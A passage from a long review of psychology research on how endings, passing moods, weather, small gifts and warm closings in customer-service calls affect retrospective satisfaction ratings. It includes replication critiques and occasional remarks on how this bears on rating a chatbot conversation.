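The worst moment and the end together were clearly the best predictor of satisfaction, explaining 65% of its variation. In the fitted model, a final reading one point higher was associated with an overall rating about 0.43 points higher for trips with the same worst moment. The standard peak-end rule, which uses the most extreme moment whether it was good or bad, did worse than the plain average. For passengers whose readings varied most, the worst moment alone predicted satisfaction better than the end alone.

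Passengers might have repeated their last reading when they filled in the final questionnaire. To check this, the researchers replaced that reading with the one before it, which was taken no more than ten minutes before the end of the trip. Combined with the worst moment, this earlier reading still predicted the final rating better than the average did.

The questionnaires favoured the end in ways that this check doesn't remove. One of the eight questions about the whole trip asked how satisfied passengers were with the situation at the end, so the overall score partly measured the ending. Some of the questions during the trip asked for a judgment of the journey so far, so a passenger's last reading was already partly a summary. The researchers also never put the average in the same model as the worst moment and the end, so their results don't show how much those two moments improve the prediction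 beyond the average alone.

Bosch and colleagues cite a conflicting 2019 travel study by Abenoza and colleagues, in which averages weighted by duration predicted satisfaction better than the peak-end rule did. Travellers in that study rated each leg of their trip with a single question after it was over. Bosch and colleagues think this difference in method may explain the conflict, which is plausible because someone who rates a whole bus ride has already smoothed over its worst minute, so the peak adds less to the prediction. Neither study had the same travellers use both methods.

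### Delay, goals and a sense of an ending

The influence of particular moments seems to weaken with time. When Strijbosch and colleagues asked their students about the film again about a week later, the average had become the best predictor, explaining 46% of the variation, while the share explained by the best part had fallen from 42% to 24%. They also describe a study of holidays by Geng and colleagues, in which peaks and ends predicted people's ratings one day and three weeks after the holiday, but not after seven weeks. One explanation, reported by Li and colleagues, is that as time passes people rely less on specific memories and more on general knowledge about that kind of event.

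The earlier colonoscopy study doesn't show whether the influence lasts longer after severe pain. According to Li and colleagues, its patients rated their pain again after one month. That is a much shorter delay than Shadmehr gives, and it falls between the holiday study's delays of three and seven weeks. A survey that appears as soon as a chat ends reaches users when the ending is likely to have the most influence.

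The peak-end rule also predicts ratings less well when the end of an experience doesn't feel like an ending. Li and colleagues note that unpleasant episodes tend to stop at a definite point, while pleasant everyday ones often trail off. In the four-week study of happiness, the end was just the last time a participant answered the survey, with no farewell or result to mark it. This makes the weak end effects in that study less surprising. They also fit Fredrickson's earlier finding that a final conversation mattered more to people who believed it was the last.

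Ratings may also depend on what people learn about their goals from the ending, although the evidence for this is mostly theoretical. Schäfer and colleagues describe Fredrickson's argument that peaks and ends carry personal meaning because people learn from the peak how good or bad an experience can get, and from the end that they can survive it. Li and colleagues make a similar argument about doctors. At the end of a visit, patients hear what to do next, and they can judge whether the plan suits them much more easily than they can judge the diagnosis. Train passengers learn in the last few minutes whether they will arrive on time. If endings influence ratings because of this kind of information, a chatbot's final message should affect ratings more when it contains the finished itinerary than when it contains only good wishes for the trip.

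## Does a passing mood change how satisfied people say they are with their lives?

A passing mood probably changes people's answers, but only a little. In the best-known experiments, published in 1983, students in a bad mood reported much less satisfaction with their lives than students in a good mood. Later studies with far more participants found a much smaller difference or none.

Life satisfaction is about the broadest retrospective rating anyone can give, and psychologists first tested the mood-as-information theory on it. The research is also relevant to the four-week study of happiness in Germany and Poland. People's last momentary rating in that study predicted their overall answer, but perhaps only because it captured their current mood.

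### Two ways for a mood to change an answer

Answering "how satisfied are you with your life?" thoroughly takes a lot of work, because a person has to review their health, work, money, friends and family, and then weigh these against each other. *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) describes the shortcut central to mood-as-information theory, in which people ask themselves, in effect, "How do I feel about this?"

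The shortcut works well if the thing people are judging caused the feeling. But people notice their feelings more readily than the causes, and they tend to assume that a feeling is about whatever they have in mind. This assumption can be unconscious, because a feeling that is present while they think about a subject seems relevant to it by default.

People stop relying on a feeling when they have reason to think it came from something other than what they are judging. Someone who blames their gloom on the rain ignores that gloom when rating their life and uses other information instead. Psychologists call this discounting. The opposite, augmentation, occurs when people feel gloomy despite something that should have cheered them up, and so treat the gloom as especially informative.

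Moods are easier to misread than emotions such as anger, which usually have an obvious target. A chatbot user annoyed about a wrong date knows why, but may not know why they feel vaguely cheerful after a friendly goodbye. The effect of a feeling also depends on the question people are answering. In experiments by Martin and colleagues, which Schwarz describes, a happy mood could lead people to judge a sad story as poor because it had failed to make them sad.

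The main rival theory, which Isen and colleagues proposed in 1978 and Bower developed in 1981, is that moods affect judgments through memory. A sad person more easily remembers sad things, such as a quarrel or a failed exam, and a happy person more easily remembers successes. The two therefore draw on different memories, even if both weigh them fairly.

Since both theories predict that happy people will report more satisfaction, putting people in a good or bad mood cannot show which is right. Giving them a false explanation for the mood can. If sad memories lower the rating, they should lower it whatever people believe about the source of their sadness. If people use the sadness itself as evidence, its effect should depend on that belief:

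| What a sad person believes about the room | Prediction if mood is information | Prediction if mood works through memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Lower rating | Lower rating |
| The room makes people depressed | Little or no reduction | Lower rating |
| The room makes people elated | Even lower rating | Lower rating |

### The room and the weather

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested these predictions in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). They described the setup two decades later in *Mood as Information*. They used a small, dark, soundproofed room that an earlier researcher had built for hearing experiments with monkeys, and told 61 undergraduates that the study was about memory for sound. Some students were told that the room had made earlier participants feel tense and depressed, and others that it had made them feel elated. A control group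 was told nothing about such effects.

The students listened to short piano sequences, which they would have to recognise 25 minutes later. To fill the time, the experimenter asked them to help develop a "Life-Event Inventory" by describing a happy or sad event from their lives in great detail. The description was meant to put them in a good or bad mood. They then answered questions about their satisfaction with life, which the experimenter presented as possible items for the same inventory.

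Students who had described a happy event reported more satisfaction than those who had described a sad one. But sad students who believed the room was depressing did not report lower satisfaction, and those who believed it should have elated them reported even less satisfaction than other sad students. The mood-as-information theory predicts this pattern. The design had favoured the memory theory, because describing a sad event brings a sad memory directly to mind, but the memory apparently had little influence once students blamed the room for their feelings.

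The memory theory could still hold if these students recalled sad things but then raised their ratings to compensate. Schwarz's account includes a partial answer. People who correct a judgment this way usually overcorrect, yet the students who blamed the room gave about the same ratings as a comparison group with no mood induction. But the 61 students were split across at least six conditions, with only about ten people in each, so a moderate overcorrection could easily have gone unnoticed.

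The second experiment used the weather instead of a laboratory mood induction. An interviewer telephoned 84 people from the University of Illinois student directory and pretended to be calling from out of town. Some calls took place on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey period, and the others on rainy days, several days into a new spell of low cloud. The interviewer either did not mention the weather, asked about it in passing ("By the way, how's the weather down there?"), or explained that the study was about how weather affects mood.

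Students said they were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather. Even a casual question about it was enough, which suggests that a survey could reduce the influence of bad moods by first asking about a likely cause.

### Why good moods were different

In both experiments, an outside explanation changed the ratings of people in bad moods but not those of people in good moods. Schwarz and Clore had half expected this, because most people feel mildly good most of the time and so might look for an explanation only when they feel bad.

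A later experiment by Bless and colleagues did not support that account. If sad people were busy trying to explain their mood, they should have had less attention to spare for tasks such as evaluating an argument, but they considered arguments more carefully than happy people did. Schwarz therefore now favours another explanation, in which a bad mood signals that something is wrong and prompts people to think analytically, while a good mood signals that all is well. On this view, happy people are less likely to wonder where their mood came from.

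If that is right, a user whom a chatbot has cheered up might not question the feeling even when its source is obvious. But the weather data also fit a simpler explanation. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, points out that the students were unusually dissatisfied on the rainy days but not unusually satisfied on the first sunny ones. Perhaps mentioning the sunshine made no difference because the sunshine had not raised anyone's rating. If so, the weather experiment is evidence that bad moods lower ratings, but provides little evidence about whether good moods raise them.

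### Dimes, football and the broader claim

Other experiments seemed to show that trivial events had large effects. Schwarz reported that finding a dime could change how satisfied people said they were with their lives, and Schwarz, Strack and colleagues reported similar effects from a football result and from sitting in a pleasant or unpleasant room.

Drawing on this research, Schwarz and Strack (1999) argued in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that people judge their life satisfaction on the spot, using whatever information is accessible at the time, rather than reporting a stable inner state. Some of that information, such as a serious illness, is almost always accessible, but some is accessible only briefly. This is a much stronger claim than that mood has some influence. If people's answers depended mainly on such passing influences, researchers could learn little about their lives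 from surveys of life satisfaction.

Replication Index's *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"* argues that the experiments cannot support such a broad conclusion. The experiments created conditions in which mood was likely to matter, so they show that people can rely on mood, but not how often they do in an ordinary survey. This objection holds even if all the original results are correct.

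### Why the original effects look too large

Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, questions the results themselves. Yap and colleagues collected all the studies they could find on mood and life satisfaction, which averaged just 11 people per condition. With two groups of 11, a difference has to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the published studies will report large effects even when the true effect is small.

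The published effects were large, typically between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations. Lucas considers this implausible because the procedure is supposed to change people's ratings by changing their mood. Suppose that describing a sad event lowers mood by one standard deviation, and that each standard deviation of mood changes life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations. The procedure should then lower life satisfaction by only 0.3 standard deviations. But many of the reported effects on life satisfaction were at least as large as the effects that such procedures typically have on mood.

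The weather experiment has the same problem. Simonsohn puts its effect at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, or about one standard deviation. Other research suggests a gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in that time, and it is hard to believe that a rainy day matters more than that.

The true effect in that experiment could have been much smaller than 1.7 points. If the 84 people were evenly divided among the six conditions, the main comparison involved only about 28 of them. With the standard deviation of 1.69 that Simonsohn calculated from the published statistics, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect is 0.4 to 3.0 points. The experiment is some evidence of an effect, but the size of that effect remains very uncertain.

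### The nine replications

Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine new studies of mood and life satisfaction, with samples five to ten times as large as those in the original studies. Lucas reports that most of the effects were not statistically significant, and that the significant ones were much smaller than the original effects. Combining the nine studies gave an effect of around 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the earlier average.

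These studies are the strongest evidence against a large effect, because they had enough participants to detect one anywhere near the original size and they addressed mood, the subject of the theory. But an effect of 0.15 standard deviations is not zero, and Lucas thinks the processes Schwarz and Strack described probably do influence answers, though usually only weakly.

Experiments on other kinds of self-report have had similar results. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021), researchers put people in good or bad moods and then asked about their working conditions, health and personality. The procedure changed most participants' moods but had little or no effect on their answers. A few individual questions, including one about job satisfaction, may have been exceptions, but the researchers ran so many statistical tests that some apparent effects were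 likely to arise by chance.

### What the weather studies can show

Researchers have also looked for the weather effect in large surveys. Feddersen and colleagues matched about 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey to weather records, and Simonsohn describes the effect they found as basically zero. Lucas and Lawless (2013) did the same with almost a million people in the United States and found no evidence that the weather on the day affected life satisfaction.

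Surveys of this size can detect very small differences. If half of the Australian answers came from sunny days and half from rainy ones, and all were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.02 points. The real margin is wider because people interviewed in the same place on the same day share the same weather, but it would have to be dozens of times wider to hide a difference of 1.7 points.

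Simonsohn considers three differences in design that might explain why the surveys did not find the original effect. One is that Schwarz and Clore chose days on which the weather should have had an unusually strong effect on mood, while the surveys covered the whole year. The first warm day of spring probably cheers people up more than another sunny day in August. But the original effect came from the rainy days, which followed several similar days. Lucas and Lawless also found that the weather had no more influence when it was unusual for the season or different from that of recent days.

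Another difference is that the Australians answered many other questions before the one about life satisfaction, so they might already have attributed their mood to something that came up earlier in the interview. Simonsohn replies that the Illinois students had also spent hours making everyday judgments, such as about their classes or friends, before the phone call. For this objection to explain the results, the weather's influence would have to wear off during an interview but return later in the day. Simonsohn accepts that this is possible, though nobody seems to have tested it.

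The third difference is that the Australian survey used a national sample, which is more varied than a group of students. Its answers still varied slightly less than the students' did, with a standard deviation of 1.52 compared with 1.69, so their spread didn't make a small effect harder to detect. The survey also interviewed the same people repeatedly, so Feddersen and colleagues could allow for lasting differences in satisfaction between people, which accounted for about half of the variation.

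Schwarz made a more fundamental objection in a 2013 email to Simonsohn. He argued that the 1983 study was about the misattribution of mood and used the weather only to change people's mood. The large surveys did not measure mood, so if the weather hardly affected how people felt, the surveys could not test whether people use their feelings to judge their lives.

Research on weather and mood supports this objection. In an online diary study of 1,233 people by Denissen and colleagues (2008), temperature, wind and sunlight affected negative feelings, but the average effect of the weather was small. Some people were more sensitive to it than others, and their personality traits did not explain why. *The mysterious inefficacy of weather* (Yarkoni, 2015) describes a study of Facebook users in 100 American cities, in which rain reduced the number of positive posts and increased the number of negative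 ones, each by about 1%.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that rain lowers people's mood by a tenth of a standard deviation, and that a drop of one standard deviation in mood lowers life satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations. Rain would then lower life satisfaction by 0.015 standard deviations, or about 0.02 points on the Australian scale. Even a survey of 90,000 answers might miss an effect that small, although the mood-as-information theory would be correct.

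Simonsohn agrees that the weather results do not refute the theory. But this defense makes the original weather experiment harder to believe, because weather that barely affects mood can hardly have lowered life satisfaction by 1.7 points through mood. The defense also does not explain the results of the nine replications by Yap and colleagues, which were studies of mood.

Some large surveys do show a weather effect. *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction* (Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad) found a statistically significant effect in two Canadian health surveys, and it was stronger among women and people in poor health. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a Chinese study by Liu, Zhang and Zhao that interviewed nearly 30,000 people in up to five rounds between 2010 and 2018. People were slightly more satisfied with their lives on sunnier days. Sunshine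 after the interview did not predict their answers, so the result is unlikely to reflect general differences between sunny and cloudy places or seasons.

These findings are compatible with a small effect of mood, but they do not show that people misread their feelings. The effect in China was stronger among people who worked outdoors, such as farmers and construction workers. More sun may have improved their mood, but good weather may also have made their lives better, which could raise their ratings without any misattribution.

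### Do answers change as moods change?

If people relied heavily on mood to judge their life satisfaction, their ratings should rise and fall with their mood. Eid and Diener (2004) measured both repeatedly over three months. Lucas reports that mood varied considerably between occasions while life satisfaction did not, and that temporary changes in life satisfaction were only weakly related to changes in mood.

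*Affect and satisfaction time dependency* (2024), in which a Croatian team repeatedly asked people about their feelings and their satisfaction in daily life, found a closer link. The team concludes that people most likely use their current feelings to judge their satisfaction, but acknowledges that a correlation cannot establish this. A good day could improve both mood and satisfaction, and people who tend to choose high numbers will give high answers to both questions.

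Schwarz and Strack saw the instability of people's answers as evidence for their view. They noted that when interviewers asked the same question about well-being twice within an hour, the correlation between the two answers did not exceed .60. Lucas and colleagues found a similar correlation, .62, in a more recent study. But these researchers had also interviewed the same people in earlier years, and both answers correlated about equally with the earlier ones, at about .40 to .50. People's answers therefore seem to combine a fairly stable opinion with a lot of variation from moment to moment. Mood may cause some of this variation, and so may indecision between, say, a 7 and an 8.

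Questionnaires that combine several questions reduce this kind of random variation. According to the Replication Index critique, scores taken a month apart correlate at more than .8. That would be surprising if mood were the main influence, because few people are in the same mood a month later.

Other features of a survey can have a larger effect. Lucas describes a 2012 study by Deaton, based on a large Gallup survey, in which people reported moderately lower life satisfaction if they had just answered questions about politics. Nobody has established whether the political questions worsened their mood or affected their answers in some other way.

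### How large an effect is still plausible?

The best available estimate of the effect, from the nine replications combined, is around 0.15 standard deviations. On a ten-point scale like those in the Illinois and Australian studies, people in a good mood would rate their lives about a quarter of a point higher than people in a bad one. If good and bad moods have equal and opposite effects, a good mood would raise a neutral person's rating by about an eighth of a point. The effect could be larger under special conditions, such as when a mood is strong and people don't know what caused it, but the original studies were too small to show how much larger.

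No one could notice a quarter-point difference in one person's answer, but a company comparing the average ratings of two groups could detect it with about 700 people in each, and a popular chatbot has far more users than that. But a friendly goodbye probably changes mood less than describing a sad event from one's own life in detail, so its effect on life satisfaction should be even smaller.

Ratings of a particular service could be either more or less sensitive to mood than ratings of a whole life. Schwarz argues that people turn to other information when they distrust their feelings, and everyone knows a great deal about their own life. Someone reviewing a hotel they barely remember has less information to use, and might rely more on mood.

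But a good mood doesn't always raise people's ratings of specific parts of their lives. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of research on how people combine feelings from different sources, describes the experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room reported greater overall well-being but less satisfaction with their housing. A likely reason is that their own rooms looked worse by comparison.

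## Can a warm closing or a good mood raise the rating of an unchanged service?

A warm closing and a good mood can probably both raise the rating of an unchanged service. Small gifts and bad weather seem to shift ratings of things they cannot have changed, but the gift experiments were small, and weather also affects who writes reviews. In stronger experiments with customer-service calls, warmer openings and closings raised satisfaction by roughly half a point out of seven. But a friendlier employee arguably provides better service, so the service was not entirely unchanged.

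### Gifts before a rating

Isen and colleagues published an early test in 1978. Shoppers in a mall who had just received a small free gift gave better ratings to the performance and repair records of products they owned, such as cars and televisions, than shoppers who had received nothing. The gift could not have changed the products, so it must have changed how people answered.

Isen and colleagues explained the result with their memory theory, which predicts that a cheerful owner will recall good trips more easily than breakdowns. In a second experiment, people who had won a computer game recalled positive material better than people who had lost. But the mood-as-information theory also explains the gift result, if owners took their pleasant feeling as a sign that the car was good.

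Later work by Isen and Shalker suggested that mood may matter most when people judge something that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. A travel plan that became usable after two corrections would fit that description.

Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee tested whether giving students chocolate affects their evaluations of teaching. According to The Daily Northwestern's *Chocolates sweeten up student assessments* (2007), they chose large lecture classes that had one professor and two discussion sections led by the same teaching assistant. In one section of each class, Youmans handed round small chocolate bars just before the students evaluated the lectures, and said the bars were left over from another event. He said this to stop students from seeing the chocolate as a present from their teacher, according to a quotation in *A sweet way for teachers to improve* (2022), a post on an economics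 blog. The chocolate was therefore an affective prime, and gratitude towards the teacher should not have influenced the ratings.

Students in the chocolate sections gave an average rating of 4.07 out of 5, compared with 3.85 in the other sections. The gap was wider on some questions. The Daily Northwestern reports that students rated the course overall 4.0 with chocolate and 3.6 without, and the instructor's friendliness 4.2 with chocolate and 3.9 without.

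This is weak evidence, because the study had only 98 students (The Harvard Crimson, *Chocolate is a legendary aphrodisiac*, 2007). The ratings had a standard deviation of almost 0.9, so a simple comparison of two groups of 49 would show a difference of at least 0.22 points by chance about one time in five. Youmans and Jee's own test gave a probability of one in twenty, right at the conventional threshold, presumably because it allowed for differences between the three classes. The study also had only six sections, so the result would look the same if the sections with chocolate happened to be livelier or met at a better time of day.

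More than a decade later, the conference presentation *Does Distributing Chocolate in Class Boost Instructor Course Ratings?* (2018) described a new attempt with a larger and more diverse sample. It noted that nobody had yet replicated the effect and that the original study had considerable shortcomings.

A trial with cookies had a better design. Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018), in *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, randomly divided 118 medical students into 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine. Ten groups had 500 grams of chocolate cookies to share during the session, and ten had none. The same teachers taught both sets of groups with the same material. Afterwards, 112 students completed a form with 38 questions:

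| Score | Cookies | No cookies | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 113.4 | 109.2 | 0.68 |
| Course material | 10.1 | 8.4 | 0.66 |
| Overall | 224.5 | 217.2 | 0.51 |

The overall score rose by only about 3%, but the scores varied so little between students that this amounts to half a standard deviation. The result for course material is the most informative, because the cookies could not have improved the material.

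The published p-value of .008 for the overall score matches a calculation that treats the 112 students as independent. But students who sat through the same session probably gave similar ratings. If a tenth of the variation lay between groups, the margin of error would be about a fifth wider, and the difference would still be statistically significant, but barely. *Availability of Cookies During an Academic Course Session Affects Evaluation of Teaching*, an economist's blog post that borrows the trial's title, gives a smaller average effect of 0.38 standard deviations, with a p-value of .028. The economist also notes that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, so they may have had some freedom to pick a favourable one, and calls for a considerably larger study.

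Unlike the chocolate, the cookies were available throughout the session. They may have made the session more enjoyable, in which case the better overall rating of the course was partly accurate. A company could not conclude from this trial that a treat at the end would raise ratings as much.

Both effects are larger than the 0.15 standard deviations that Yap and colleagues found when they combined nine studies of mood and life satisfaction. People may well rely more on mood when they rate a course than when they rate their lives. But the course studies had only about 50 people in each group, so they may also exaggerate the effect, as the small early studies of life satisfaction probably did.

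### Hotel reviews on rainy days

Weather allows much larger studies of mood, because it affects many people at once and none of them can choose it. Brandes and Dover (2022), in *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, combined 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with weather records for the hotel and the reviewer's home. People often write a review days after they get back, so rain at home on that day may worsen their mood but cannot have affected their stay.

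Hotel ratings were 0.1 points lower on average in reviews written on rainy days. That was 59% of the difference in average rating between four-star and five-star hotels, which implies that the difference was only about 0.17 points. People also wrote 6.5% more reviews on rainy days. In an analysis of almost 300,000 review texts, rainy-day reviews were less positive, but longer and more detailed.

According to a summary from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, the effect also did not depend on the weather during the stay. This separates the study from others in which bad weather could have made the experience itself worse. The Jakarta Post's *Diners more likely to leave bad restaurant reviews on rainy days* (2019) describes an analysis of comment cards from 32 restaurants in Florida, where the odds of a negative comment were about three times higher on rainy days. Those diners filled in the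 cards at the restaurant, so they may have arrived wet or had to sit indoors. Leoni and co-authors (2024) found in more than 300,000 Booking.com reviews that unexpected weather during a stay changed the rating, but a week of unexpected rain also makes a beach holiday worse.

Brandes and Dover suggest that rain puts people in a worse mood, which lowers their ratings, and gives them more free time, which leads more of them to write reviews. But if people who review hotels only when they are stuck indoors are harder to please, the average rating would fall on rainy days even if nobody's mood changed.

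The extra reviews alone are unlikely to explain the whole drop. If 100 people would have written a review on a dry day and rain adds another 6.5, the additional reviews would have to be about 1.6 points lower than the usual ones to lower the average by 0.1 points. That is a very large gap when four-star and five-star hotels differ by 0.17. But 6.5% is a net increase. Rain may discourage some people from writing while encouraging a larger number of others, and then a smaller difference between the two groups' ratings would be enough to explain the drop.

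*The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found that reviews were less favourable at weekends, when people are usually in a better mood. If mood decided ratings, weekend reviews should have been more favourable, as employees of review platforms expected when the researchers asked them. In almost 400 million reviews from 33 platforms, the share of five-star ratings was 3% lower at weekends in relative terms (a share of 60% would fall to about 58%), and the share of one- to three-star ratings was 6% higher. The pattern appeared on 26 of the 33 platforms.

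The main reason for lower weekend ratings seems to be that different people write reviews then. Those who posted only at weekends gave lower ratings than those who posted only during the week, and mentioned friends and family less often. Some reviewers who posted at both times were harsher at weekends too, but on most platforms this difference was smaller and less consistent. Bayerl and colleagues also ran two studies in which they randomly varied when people received a review request, and weekend requests brought in more negative reviews.

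The weekend results show that a change in who writes reviews can outweigh any effect of mood, and rainy days, like weekends, give people more time to write. The results don't rule out an effect of mood. Some research finds that people feel worse on Sundays, and a larger change in who writes could mask a small benefit from better moods.

Restaurant reviews from Shanghai point more towards mood. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2021), in *How rainy-day blues affect customers’ evaluation behavior*, matched 149,388 reviews by 42,007 customers with hourly weather data. The booking platform recorded when each customer ate and when they wrote the review, so the researchers could look at the weather at both times. Customers gave lower ratings when it was raining as they wrote, and the effect was weaker for those who had enjoyed the meal. Reviews written while it was raining were also shorter than usual,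 whereas the hotel reviews were longer. If rain lowered ratings mainly by attracting people with time to spare, we would expect longer reviews in Shanghai as well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rain makes people tired and less willing to write.

In an earlier version of *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, titled *Are Online Reviewers Susceptible to Unrelated, Random Events?*, the effect of rain was weaker for experienced reviewers and for people who had stayed longer at the hotel. This fits the idea that people rely on their mood when they have little else to judge by. A longer stay gives a guest more to remember, and an experienced reviewer may have a settled way of judging hotels.

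The evidence does not show whether people mistook gloom about the weather for dissatisfaction with the hotel, or whether rain reminded them of things that went wrong, as the memory theory predicts. In *Do Online Reviews Truly Represent the Writer's Experience?* (2024), a plain-language account of the hotel research, Dover favours the mood-as-information theory but acknowledges that the researchers could not ask the reviewers for their reasons, and doubts that the reviewers could have given them.

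The hotel result may differ from the large surveys, which found almost no effect of weather on life satisfaction, partly because online reviewers decide for themselves whether to respond, whereas survey interviewers choose whom to ask. Chatbot users also decide for themselves when the rating box is optional. A friendly goodbye could therefore raise the average score by making contented users more willing to leave a rating, without changing anyone's opinion.

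### Warm words in customer-service calls

Unlike a gift or a rainy day, a goodbye is part of the service. The most relevant research on goodbyes comes from customer-service calls. In *When Language Matters*, Packard, Li and Berger (2024) examined whether it matters when in a call an employee speaks warmly.

The researchers first obtained recordings of 200 calls to an online retailer, of which 185 were fully audible. The calls lasted about six minutes on average, and at the end of each, the customer rated the employee's helpfulness from 1 to 4. A word-counting program measured the share of the employee's words that were emotional, such as "happy" or "horrible", and the share that were about thinking, such as "diagnose". The researchers treated emotional words as a sign of warmth and thinking words as a sign of competence.

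To compare calls of different lengths, they rescaled each one to run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Their model, in its simplest form, is

rating = a + ∫ β(t) × [X(t) − μ(t)] dt + error, with t running from 0 to 1.

Here X(t) is the warmth of the employee's language at point t in a particular call, μ(t) is the average warmth at that point across all calls, and a is a constant. The curve β(t) shows how the rating varies with extra warmth at each point. If β(t) is above zero near the end, customers who heard a warmer closing than usual tended to give higher ratings. A flat curve would mean only the total amount of warmth matters.

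Warm language went with higher ratings in roughly the first and last quarters of the call, but not in the middle. Competent language went with higher ratings in the middle and lower ratings at the start, and made no clear difference for most of the closing stretch. Packard and colleagues found a similar pattern in 204 calls to an American airline, where customers said how willing they were to recommend the company. The retailer's employees were not already speaking this way, since their language was not especially warm at the start and did not become most businesslike in the middle.

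These correlations are harder to interpret for closings than for openings, because by the end of a call the employee knows whether the customer is happy. A customer whose refund has come through may thank the employee warmly and get a warm reply, in which case the satisfaction caused the warm closing. To account for this, the researchers' model for the retailer included whether the employee had solved the problem, how serious it was and, in the fullest version, how the customer spoke from moment to moment. But these controls can't capture everything an employee might notice in a customer's voice.

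Experiments avoid the problem, because the researchers decide how the employee speaks. In the largest experiment, 686 people each read a transcript of one of five real calls to the retailer. Half read the original, and half read a version in which the employee used warmer language, such as "no worries", in the first and last quarters. Asked how satisfied they would be with the employee on a scale from 1 to 7, readers gave the originals 4.61 and the warmer versions 5.10. The benefit did not differ detectably between the five calls.

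The warmer versions probably contained more warm language in total, so the result might have come from the amount rather than the timing. Another experiment, with 154 people and an invented airline call, kept the number of warm and competent words the same. Satisfaction was 5.74 when the warm words came at the start and end, and 5.06 when they came in the middle.

A third experiment, with 146 people, compared an employee who used competent language throughout a call about shipping with one who opened and closed warmly. For example, the first asked how they might assist the customer, while the other hoped that the customer was enjoying the day. Here are the main comparisons, with rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published averages and standard deviations:

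| Comparison with a warm opening and closing | People | Rating | Warm opening and closing | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original calls | 686 | Satisfaction | 5.10 | 4.61 | 0.49 (0.2 to 0.8) |
| Warm words in the middle | 154 | Satisfaction | 5.74 | 5.06 | 0.68 (0.3 to 1.1) |
| Competent throughout | 146 | Satisfaction | 6.30 | 5.87 | 0.43 (0.2 to 0.7) |
| Competent throughout | 146 | Helpfulness | 6.14 | 5.84 | 0.30 (0.0 to 0.6) |

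All the differences favour a warm opening and closing, and the researchers registered the two larger experiments in advance. The gains are also much bigger than the roughly one-eighth of a point that a good mood might add to a life satisfaction rating. This isn't surprising, since the questions were about the employee, whose manner the researchers had changed.

Much of the gain in ratings may be deserved, since someone who calls about a lost parcel may want kind treatment as well as the parcel.

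The ratings of helpfulness are more revealing, because the employee offered the same help in both versions. Packard and colleagues found signs that people thought the warmer employee was more competent, and that this partly explained the higher helpfulness scores. So a friendly manner may have improved people's opinion of the work, much as the cookies improved students' opinion of the course material. But the difference in helpfulness was only just statistically significant, and some people may count kindness as help.

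### What does a warm ending do by itself?

The experiments in the table changed the opening and closing together, so they cannot show how much a warm goodbye adds. In the experiment with equal numbers of warm words, moving those words to the middle of the call also removed competent language from the part where the employee had to solve the problem. Customers may have disliked that more than they missed the warm ending.

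Packard and colleagues came closer to an answer with another experiment, in which 603 people read one of eight versions of a call. The opening, middle and closing could each be warm or competent, and the eight versions covered every combination. The version with a warm opening, a competent middle and a warm closing received higher satisfaction ratings than each of the other seven. Three of those comparisons change only one part of the call:

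| Opening | Middle | Closing | What differs from the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Competent | Warm | (best version) |
| Warm | Competent | Competent | Only the closing |
| Competent | Competent | Warm | Only the opening |
| Warm | Warm | Warm | Only the middle |

The first comparison is the best evidence in this research that a warm ending can raise a rating by itself. Both calls began the same way and dealt with the problem the same way, but people were more satisfied when the employee closed warmly, and they rated that employee as more helpful. The published effect size for helpfulness implies a difference of at least a third of a standard deviation, but with only about 75 people per version, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

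The experiments were a fairly strict test because both closings were polite and cheerful. Packard and colleagues contrast a warm ending, "My pleasure. Take care now," with a more businesslike one, "I'm glad we could solve that for you. Bye now." An abrupt ending might have produced a larger gap.

But a warm opening helped too. People preferred the best version to the one that differed only in its opening, which would be hard to explain if they judged the call by its last moments alone. Adding pleasant moments did not always help, since warmth throughout did worse than warmth at both ends. The researchers suggest that people may expect a call to follow a familiar social pattern, with a friendly greeting and farewell and the business in between.

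The reported tests compare the other versions with the best one, which always had a warm opening, so they do not show whether a warm goodbye can make up for a cold opening. The experiments also did not include a call in which the employee failed and then said something kind, which is the most important case for a company that wants to know whether a goodbye can hide poor service. After a failure, a customer might find a cheerful closing irritating.

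The people in these experiments were also reading about someone else's call. They had not waited on hold or worried about their own money, and they could read in a minute or two what would have taken much longer to live through. The closing lines would have been fresh in their minds when they answered. A real customer cares more about whether the parcel arrives, which could make the employee's manner matter less. But kindness probably affects people more when someone is talking to them than when they read about it. Packard and colleagues recommend field experiments in which a company randomly varies how its employees speak to real customers.

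Such an experiment could also help separate the ways a closing affects a rating. Packard and colleagues did not collect momentary ratings, so we can't tell from their results whether people gave the ending too much weight or enjoyed the call more. They also asked for every rating straight after the transcript, so we don't know whether the effect would outlast a lift in mood.

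## Does a better ending leave a person better off?

A better ending leaves a person better off if it makes the experience more pleasant or leads to something good. It is less clear whether a person gains from an ending that improves only their memory of the experience. On one view, wellbeing over a period is the sum of how good or bad each moment felt, so people who give the ending extra weight are making a mistake. On the other view, the order of events can matter in itself, and memories matter because people live with them and act on them.

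### The case for adding up the moments

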